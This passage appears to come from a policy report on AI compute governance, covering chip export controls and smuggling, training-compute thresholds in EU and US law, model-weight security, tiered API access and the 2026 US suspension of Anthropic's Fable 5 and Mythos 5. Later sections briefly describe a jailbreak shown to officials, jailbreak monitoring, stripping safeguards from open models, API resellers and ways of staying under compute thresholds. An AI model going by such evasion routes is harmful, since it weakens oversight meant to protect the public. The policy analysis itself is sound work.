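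The rule also covers chips a data centre already has if their use later changes. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat should work well on a cloud company that wants to buy Nvidia's next chips, but it is weaker against one that has all the chips it wants or expects to buy more through a front company.

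Much depends on what the seller knows, and a server maker may not learn who will rent the machines. A Chinese customer can also rent through a company registered elsewhere. Partly to deal with diversion, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies' own operations there. The Malaysian company's order would therefore need a licence even if the company had no Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster reports that the government is taking comments until January 2027. The firm expects the limit and the method of adding sites together to be among the main issues. It is too early to say how much renting the rule has stopped.

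### Chinese chips as a substitute

Chinese developers can also switch to substitutes, mainly Huawei's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips add up to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025. Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, which is about 23 million H100-equivalents.

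Huawei's chips are also individually weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950, Huawei's best chip of 2026, does about half as many operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips. For work that depends mainly on how fast the memory can supply data, one version of the Ascend 950 may offer about as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

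High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind that Chinese factories can make in quantity. About 510,000 more, or about a third of the total, depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied. This substitute for controlled chips therefore still relies partly on an input that the United States and its allies control. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

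Critics of the controls, including Huang, argue that they help China build its own industry. ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia’s AI Empire?* quotes his warning that Huawei "has got China covered" if American companies stay out. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but some evidence supports him. Huawei overtook Nvidia in China after the United States restricted the H20, and it expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*.

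But the Chinese government is also pushing its companies towards domestic chips. In April 2026, after Washington had allowed sales of the H200, the US commerce secretary confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from the chip in China. The newsletter AI Central attributes this partly to Beijing's decision to steer demand to Chinese suppliers. Some H200s arrived later, about 40,000 by Grunewald's estimate in November. Given Beijing's push, Huawei would probably have gained many of these customers even without American controls.

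The controls on chips and the controls on chipmaking equipment also have opposite effects on Huawei. Restricting Nvidia's sales gives Huawei more customers and more money to invest, while restricting its access to lithography machines and memory reduces the number of chips it can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If that is right, the controls have sped up China's effort to replace foreign chips, but that effort has not yet produced an adequate replacement. A Chinese breakthrough in lithography or memory would change this, and forecasts that far ahead could easily be wrong.

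### Do leaky controls still matter?

A control can let many chips through and still leave restricted buyers with too few. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power built since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. Heavy spending by American companies explains part of that gap, so prices are better evidence of a shortage.

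Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. This premium suggests that Chinese companies can't easily get as many as they want, because otherwise dealers would undercut one another until it covered little more than transport and paperwork. At those prices, a developer with a fixed budget gets only half to two-thirds as many chips. The developer also can't expect Nvidia to repair them, which matters more for a cluster of thousands than for a single server.

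Developers' behaviour also suggests that they lack easy access to good chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. According to filings that Grunewald describes, Moonshot, another Chinese developer, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

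Enforcement has been small compared with the trade. In the mid-2020s, BIS had a budget of roughly $190 million a year and several hundred staff, who also handle controls on many other goods. At the price implied by the Supermicro figures, 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost almost $12 billion. The alleged Supermicro orders alone were worth about 13 times the agency's annual budget. Reselling those servers at the reported premiums would earn smugglers an extra $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion between them, enough to pay for lawyers, shell companies and many failed shipments.

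More enforcement could be worth the money even if it stopped only a little of the smuggling. If an extra $100 million a year prevented a tenth of the smuggling that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, or 48,000 H100-equivalents, it would cost about $2,100 per H100-equivalent, roughly an eighth of the price. If developers replaced half of the lost chips with rented or Chinese ones, the cost per H100-equivalent of net reduction would double to about $4,200. These figures leave out the burden of delays and paperwork on lawful buyers, which will probably grow now that every large non-American cloud company in Malaysia or Brazil needs a licence.

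## Large training runs and compute thresholds

A government that can't track every AI chip may still be able to monitor the largest training runs. Several laws now set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the developer has legal duties. Those duties apply whether the developer bought, rented or smuggled its chips.

A very large training run has some of the features of a chokepoint. Only a few companies can do one, and each does so only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The run lasts for weeks or months, so officials have time to ask questions before the model is finished. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the biggest data centres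 are also impossible to hide from satellites and power-grid monitoring. Barnett and Rahman both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

### The arithmetic of a training run

Developers can estimate the size of a run before they start it. For most language models, the usual formula is:

*C ≈ 6 × P × D*

C is the total computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (another name for the weights), and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

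Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

*6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP*

That is well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below California's 10^26. It is also close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024.

The other method starts from the hardware:

*C = N × L × H × U*

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak rate, and U the share of that peak the chips achieve. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them at 40% of peak do 4 × 10^18 a second. At that rate the run takes 9 million seconds, or about 104 days.

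It also uses 25 million chip-hours. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, an illustrative figure, the run costs $50 million, and a run that barely reaches the EU's threshold costs $14 million. Plenty of companies could afford that. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of reaching the threshold at tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were developing such models at the time.

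The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accepts either method and allows an error of 30%, which is very loose by the standards of plutonium accounting. A run estimated at 8 × 10^24 could actually be just above the EU's line, but this matters little if the line is only a rough guide to which models deserve attention.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

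The EU by default classes a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Because developers reserve their chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main run begins. Developers of these models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

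A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to comply while the Commission considers the argument. Promising safeguards doesn't remove a model from the class. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a recall, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating the models has 36 staff.

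California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It also protects whistleblowers. Some of the duties, including updating the framework every year, apply only to "large" developers (ZwillGen, 2025), which the law defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million (California Legislature, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

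New York was still considering a bill, the RAISE Act, when California enacted SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The agreed version gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so developers should have no duties under it yet.

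The United States also had a national reporting rule, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and how they were protecting the resulting models. A month after the revocation, xAI released Grok-3, the first publicly known model above the order's general threshold, though xAI presumably did much of the training while the order still applied.

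| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26, for developers above $500 million in revenue | Due to start in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |

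None of these laws makes a developer get permission before it trains a model. They also rely on the developer to report itself.

### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. It suspects that another 22 models used less compute than that but can't rule them out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the total as of December 2026 is certainly higher.

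Only two of the 33, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It doesn't give the number of companies behind them, and it leaves out models that developers never announce.

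Outsiders often have to estimate these figures. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI infers the computation from the model's test scores. On models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an outside estimate of 10^25 can't show whether a model is above the EU's threshold. The list that the AI Act requires the Commission to publish should be more reliable because developers have to submit their figures.

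### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Many developers rent their chips, so a cloud company could check them as a chemical seller checks a buyer. Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring both cloud companies and developers to report large runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding "know your customer" checks like those in banking, in which the company verifies each customer's identity. The US Commerce Department proposed such rules for foreign customers in January 2024 but had not finalized them when Biden left office.

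A cloud company could notice a large run without reading its customers' data, because it already bills them for chips and hours. Even at its peak rate, an H100 would need about 2.8 million hours to do 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and at 40% of peak it would need almost 7 million. A customer who rents 3,000 H100s for 30 days uses 2.2 million chip-hours, too few to cross that threshold. If a customer rented 10,000 for the same period, that would be 7.2 million chip-hours, and the company would have good reason to ask what the chips were for.

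The answer may well be innocent, since a bill doesn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering a chatbot's users. A customer could also spread one run over several cloud companies and stay below the reporting level at each, as buyers of chemicals do when they split an order, so somebody would have to collect the reports and add them up. (The November 2026 export rule relies on a comparable count of chips, but mainly for Chinese customers.)

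Cloud reporting would also miss developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* raises the possibility of selling the latest chips only to developers who accept oversight. Even the richest companies could then be refused chips, though this would work only while they keep needing new ones from the same few suppliers.

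### Less computation for the same ability

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

*t = ln 10 ÷ ln r*

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.303 ÷ 1.099). An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take 10^25 FLOP by early 2029.

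| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer who wanted to match Grok-3 in December 2026, 22 months after its release, would need only about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold of 10^26. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025. If that is right, GPT-5 used about a seventh of the computation of Grok-3 and also fell below the threshold.

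At the same time, the largest training runs keep growing, by 4.6-fold a year in Epoch AI's central projection. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models, while it becomes possible to build models below it with the abilities that worried legislators.

### More computation at the time of use

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it use more computation on each one. A "reasoning" model writes out many steps, and sometimes several attempts, before it replies. Training thresholds don't count this computation.

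Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model needs 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each. A 500-token answer takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as much, or 4 × 10^16. The training run used as much computation as 900 million of these longer answers, so someone monitoring for large totals of computation would not notice one user asking a dangerous question.

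Barnett argues that compute controls could still help here, because a model that becomes dangerous only after an enormous amount of computation during use may need a large cluster that officials already monitor. This seems more plausible for a project like automating AI research, which could involve running thousands of copies for months, than for answering a single question about a pathogen.

### Learning from another model's outputs

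In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The student gains some of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training.

The Commission's guidelines leave much of this computation out of the count. A developer who generates private training text with a model has to include the work of generating it, even for text it throws away. But it doesn't have to include the work of training the teacher. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of lessons, and a student with 30 billion parameters trains on five trillion tokens that include them:

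| Step | FLOP | Counts towards the student's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Writing the lessons | 8 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Training the student | 9 × 10^23 | Yes |

The student's total is 1.7 × 10^24, about a sixth of the EU's threshold. A sensible argument for this rule is that a student is usually weaker than its teacher, and counting the teacher's computation would bring in a great many small models. But some of those students will be more capable than the large models of two years earlier. The New York legislature had tried to address this in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own computation cost more than $5 million.

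*Beyond Training* (2026) relays a list of ways to stay under a threshold, including reusing parts of existing models. On paper, the European Commission's guidelines make this harder by requiring developers who build on existing weights to count the computation that went into them. Ansari reports that adjusting a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation, so without this rule a developer could make large changes while reporting very little computation.

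### Runs split across sites

Dividing a run among several data centres doesn't change the total computation, so the developer still has to report it, but it can make an unreported run harder to find. Rahman simulated a developer who uses only small sites joined by ordinary internet connections, and estimated that the hardware would cost $31 million for a 10^25 run and $3.8 billion for a 10^26 run. Small sites also waste a lot of the computation, so the 10^26 run would produce a model no better than an ordinary run of about 2 × 10^25.

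These figures extrapolate from much smaller experiments, and the methods are improving. For now, they suggest that a determined company could hide a training run at the EU's threshold, but that hiding one at California's would be very expensive and produce a rather disappointing model. Rahman recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring owners to register clusters with a lot of memory as well as those with a lot of processing power.

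### A first filter, and what it misses

Supporters of thresholds accept most of these criticisms. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats computation only as an initial filter. Officials use it to choose which models to examine, and then use tests to help decide which safeguards each model needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts advising the state, takes much the same view. Computation is attractive as a filter because a developer can estimate it before training a model, and the owner of the data centre can check it afterwards.

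This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold. Their developers lose some time and money, and in Europe they can ask for an exemption. It works much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because they are exempt from the tests that would have revealed the danger.

As a partial remedy, the European Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class regardless of its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent experts. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But someone has to notice the model first, and its developer may have released it by then.

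Lowering the threshold to 10^23 FLOP would catch more of these models but considerably increase the Commission's workload. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above that level, about ten times as many as it has found above 10^25. Each of the Commission's 36 evaluators would have roughly nine models to assess instead of one.

A legislature could look at the developer's size instead. Revenue is easy to audit, and a revenue test spares universities and small firms. But a start-up with a billion dollars from investors and almost no sales can train a very capable model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers general developer-level thresholds undesirable at present. SB 53 combines compute and revenue tests, so such a start-up would have some duties but not the heaviest ones. Researchers have also studied a test for the EU based on a model's reach,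 meaning how widely people use it. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, using reach could bring more companies under the rules and require officials to learn how to monitor harms such as bias and misinformation.

The most direct alternative is to test what a model can do. European law already works this way in principle, since training computation only creates a presumption and a model's classification ultimately depends on whether it matches the most advanced models. That standard rises as the field improves, so a model could lose its classification because rivals have overtaken it, even though it remains just as useful to a bomb maker.

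Tests also come late, after the model has been trained, and they can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. For these reasons, Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want governments to be able to pause AI development, would keep computation as the trigger and use tests to adjust the threshold. For example, if a new model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP got the same results as one trained with 10^26 FLOP, regulators would lower the threshold by 40%. This seems better than a fixed threshold, provided the regulator can move quickly.

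The EU has not moved quickly so far to update its compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of late July. It isn't obvious whether it should go up or down, since a regulator short of staff would want to raise it and one worried about distilled models would want to lower it.

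Proposals for international agreements differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which would ban training above a stated limit. Those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest would have outlawed all 33 models on Epoch AI's list, while the two most lenient would have allowed every model on it that has a compute estimate.

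## Model weights and access to models

At the end of a large training run, the developer has a file of weights that anyone with enough chips could use. Its size is easy to work out:

*File size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter*

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Its weights take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter or 5.6 terabytes at two, and either version would fit on a single large hard drive. The 400-billion-parameter model in the training example would need 0.4 to 0.8 terabytes.

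Before release, a model's weights look like an excellent chokepoint, because a few companies hold the most capable models on their own guarded servers and nobody else can run them. The chokepoint is gone once the weights are stolen or published. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 needs at least 35 H100s to hold it in memory at one byte per parameter, which would cost $70 an hour at $2 per chip. No seller checks who that person is or watches what they do. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

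### Guarding the weights

The usual scale for weight security comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels, based on the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop:

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
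| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

The report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

The size of the file makes the weights a little harder to steal. Copying 2.8 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes about six hours. If the developer limits a cluster's outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, copying takes 32 days, and security staff could notice the theft in that time. Customers could still use the model, because a 500-token answer is only about two kilobytes and the cluster could send 500 a second within the limit. But a thief who carries out a hard drive avoids the limit, and a popular model runs on many clusters, so the developer has to protect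 a copy on each one.

It is hard to check how well developers do this. In the FAR.AI talk *Security*, a speaker on data centre security said that the companies' security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own laptops. The top level remains mostly a goal, and the first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. European law requires developers of the largest models to protect those models against theft, but customers and other governments can't easily compare one company's protection with another's.

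A developer also has to protect what its staff know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that training methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. A rival that learns the methods still has to train a model, so chip controls may slow it down.

### The export control on weights

The United States had an export control on model weights for 22 months but never enforced it. The diffusion rule of January 2025 introduced the control by adding entry 4E091 to the US control list. The entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes it as a worldwide licence requirement, but *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* reports an exception for companies headquartered in allied and partner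 countries.

The rule also gave cloud companies a new warning sign. An American cloud company that helped a foreign firm's US subsidiary train a model this large was supposed to consider whether handing over the weights might lead to diversion.

In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The entry remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the new rule on remote access formally removed it, according to Morrison Foerster.

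Even if fully enforced, the control would have covered very few models. Only Grok-3 and perhaps Claude Opus 4 are above the 10^26 FLOP threshold on Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025. If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, OpenAI could have exported the weights of its August 2025 flagship model without a licence. The control applied only to weights, so developers could still have sold foreign customers access to a model running on an American server.

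Open-weight models were exempt, because US export rules generally don't cover published information and a licence requirement can do little to control a file that anyone can download. The exemption had little effect at the time, since no open-weight model was known to have used enough computation to need a licence otherwise. But it created an odd incentive, because a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one Brazilian company but not to publish them for the whole world.

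### How far open-weight models trail

The effectiveness of a control on closed models depends partly on how soon an open-weight model catches up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of this lag. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another by the British government's AI institute.

| Date | Source | What it measured | Lag |
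|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| August 2026 | British institute, via Semafor | Cyber ability | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |

The newest figure, from 16 October, is for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The longer lags in the table come from narrower tests, so the table doesn't show that open models are falling further behind. The two estimates of general ability differ by only a month.

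The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to do well on them. If so, the private tests are a better guide, and the other estimates may be somewhat too short.

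With a lag of six or seven months, hacking abilities found only in closed models in April 2026 would appear in downloadable models by October or November. Defenders can use that time to fix their software, but they have to be quick. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw.

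Attackers who download a model can also remove its safeguards, as Semafor notes.

The United States would find it hard to stop the publication of model weights. Its courts haven't settled whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing law include free-speech protections in case they do. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Even a law that survived in court could not make Moonshot or Z.ai apply for an American licence before publishing in China.

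### Selling answers and keeping the weights

A developer that sells access to a model but keeps the weights has far more power as a gatekeeper than a chemical company, which cannot monitor how a buyer uses a chemical after delivery. The developer can examine every request and close an account at any time, so it can monitor customers as what Kraakman calls a "chaperone" as well as turn them away as a "bouncer".

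Identity checks are the simplest control. A developer can ask for a name and a payment card, or for company documents if the customer wants more dangerous access. These checks establish only what the developer asks about. A payment card doesn't show whether a customer in Boston is a US or French citizen. When the US government made nationality relevant in June 2026, Anthropic had no quick way to determine it.

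Companies can monitor what customers do once they have access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company combined safeguards inside the service with monitoring for jailbreaks, which are ways of bypassing those safeguards. It kept customers' data for 30 days to study any jailbreaks that succeeded. Before the launch, testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly, but Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually.

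These controls also burden harmless users. By Anthropic's own account, many complained that the safeguards blocked too much, and the 30-day rule made the service less attractive to customers who wanted privacy.

Monitoring also has trouble with requests that can be useful or dangerous depending on who makes them. A security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in software. Tiered access deals with this by making the answer depend on the customer. Anthropic's November 2026 launch announcement describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

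Anthropic had made a similar split in June. It offered Fable 5 to everyone but limited Mythos 5 to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). After Fable 5 returned in July, blocked requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, The Free Press Journal reports. OpenAI also has a restricted model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, which it has given to organisations including British banks, according to the accountants' institute ICAEW.

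Tiers like these resemble Europe's rules on hydrogen peroxide, which let businesses buy a stronger solution than the public can. Unlike a peroxide seller, the developer can withdraw the stronger version later. But it has to choose the approved organisations well, and a small firm with good reasons to use Mythos may find them harder to prove than a bank would.

### Resold access and cheap open models

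On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, writes that attackers connect software built by security testers to probe networks to an AI model that selects the next step. The NCSC wrote that they power this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model.

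A reseller opens an account that passes the developer's checks, then sells access to people who might fail them or want to stay hidden. This resembles a straw purchase of a gun, but the developer is better placed than a gun dealer because the hidden customer has to keep coming back. An account whose requests seem to come from dozens of unrelated people should look suspicious, and closing it cuts off all of them. The reseller can then open another account, so the developer has to keep finding new ones. A rival developer can also use resold access to collect answers for distillation.

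People who use open models avoid the developer's monitoring altogether. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point about Anthropic's reports on misuse. Anthropic caught a state-sponsored group that had turned Anthropic's coding tool into an automated attack platform, but the company can see only misuse of its own models. Skilled attackers may choose open models for that reason. Better monitoring by developers of closed models could therefore reduce the misuse they see partly by driving attackers to open ones.

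One of the attack tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. But Martin reports that, in the NCSC's view, none of the weaknesses were new, the current tools are easy to detect, and standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools made attackers faster and more persistent, and lowered their costs. For this kind of harm, securing the targets may do more good than restricting models further, especially once capable models are free to download.

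### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In 2026 the US government began to use developers as gatekeepers. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the agencies also had to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government could then examine the model for up to 30 days before the developer released it to trusted partners.

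Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Because Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in describing the evidence as weak, and the government did not give its own account in the letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model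 disappear* reports that the jailbreak apparently came from Amazon.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote on 30 June that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed a licence any longer. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic said that government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the withdrawal was necessary.

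A single letter to Anthropic cut off a product that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it took effect the same day. Chip controls have never worked this quickly or easily, because officials have to trace hardware through chains of front companies. But the letter would have achieved almost nothing if Anthropic had published the weights. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also took the model away from Americans, including people who were using it to protect their systems.

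### Is this a licensing system?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the United States now has a licensing system for advanced models in all but name. He accepts that no single step created it and bases his case on how the steps fit together. Two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best product and would not have felt free to refuse. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide launch.

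Some people on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order had really set up an involuntary approval system, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. On the day of the order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics had praised it for rejecting mandatory licensing, but warned that the voluntary review could turn into "a de facto gatekeeping regime" that favoured established companies (ICLE, *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026).

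The main argument against the label is the order's own statement that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. An article in Just Security adds that the president would need a new law or some existing authority to create one, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt without either. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, makes nearly the opposite complaint to Conner's, that the order built a framework for good oversight but failed to make it mandatory.

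These objections to the order are sound, but the government acted against Anthropic under export law instead, which already lets the Commerce Department require licences. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence to serve a foreign customer. Transformer argues that export law was never designed for this, and calls the result the worst kind of licensing because it came after release and followed no agreed test.

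On balance, Conner is right about the pressure on the largest American developers, who would be taking a serious risk if they released a model over the government's objection. The word "system" in the label is more doubtful, because the evidence is mainly two cases within a month, one of them a request that OpenAI accepted. A chemical company that wants a licence can read the conditions, while AI developers' duties are partly secret. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether participating companies could share their models with other governments.

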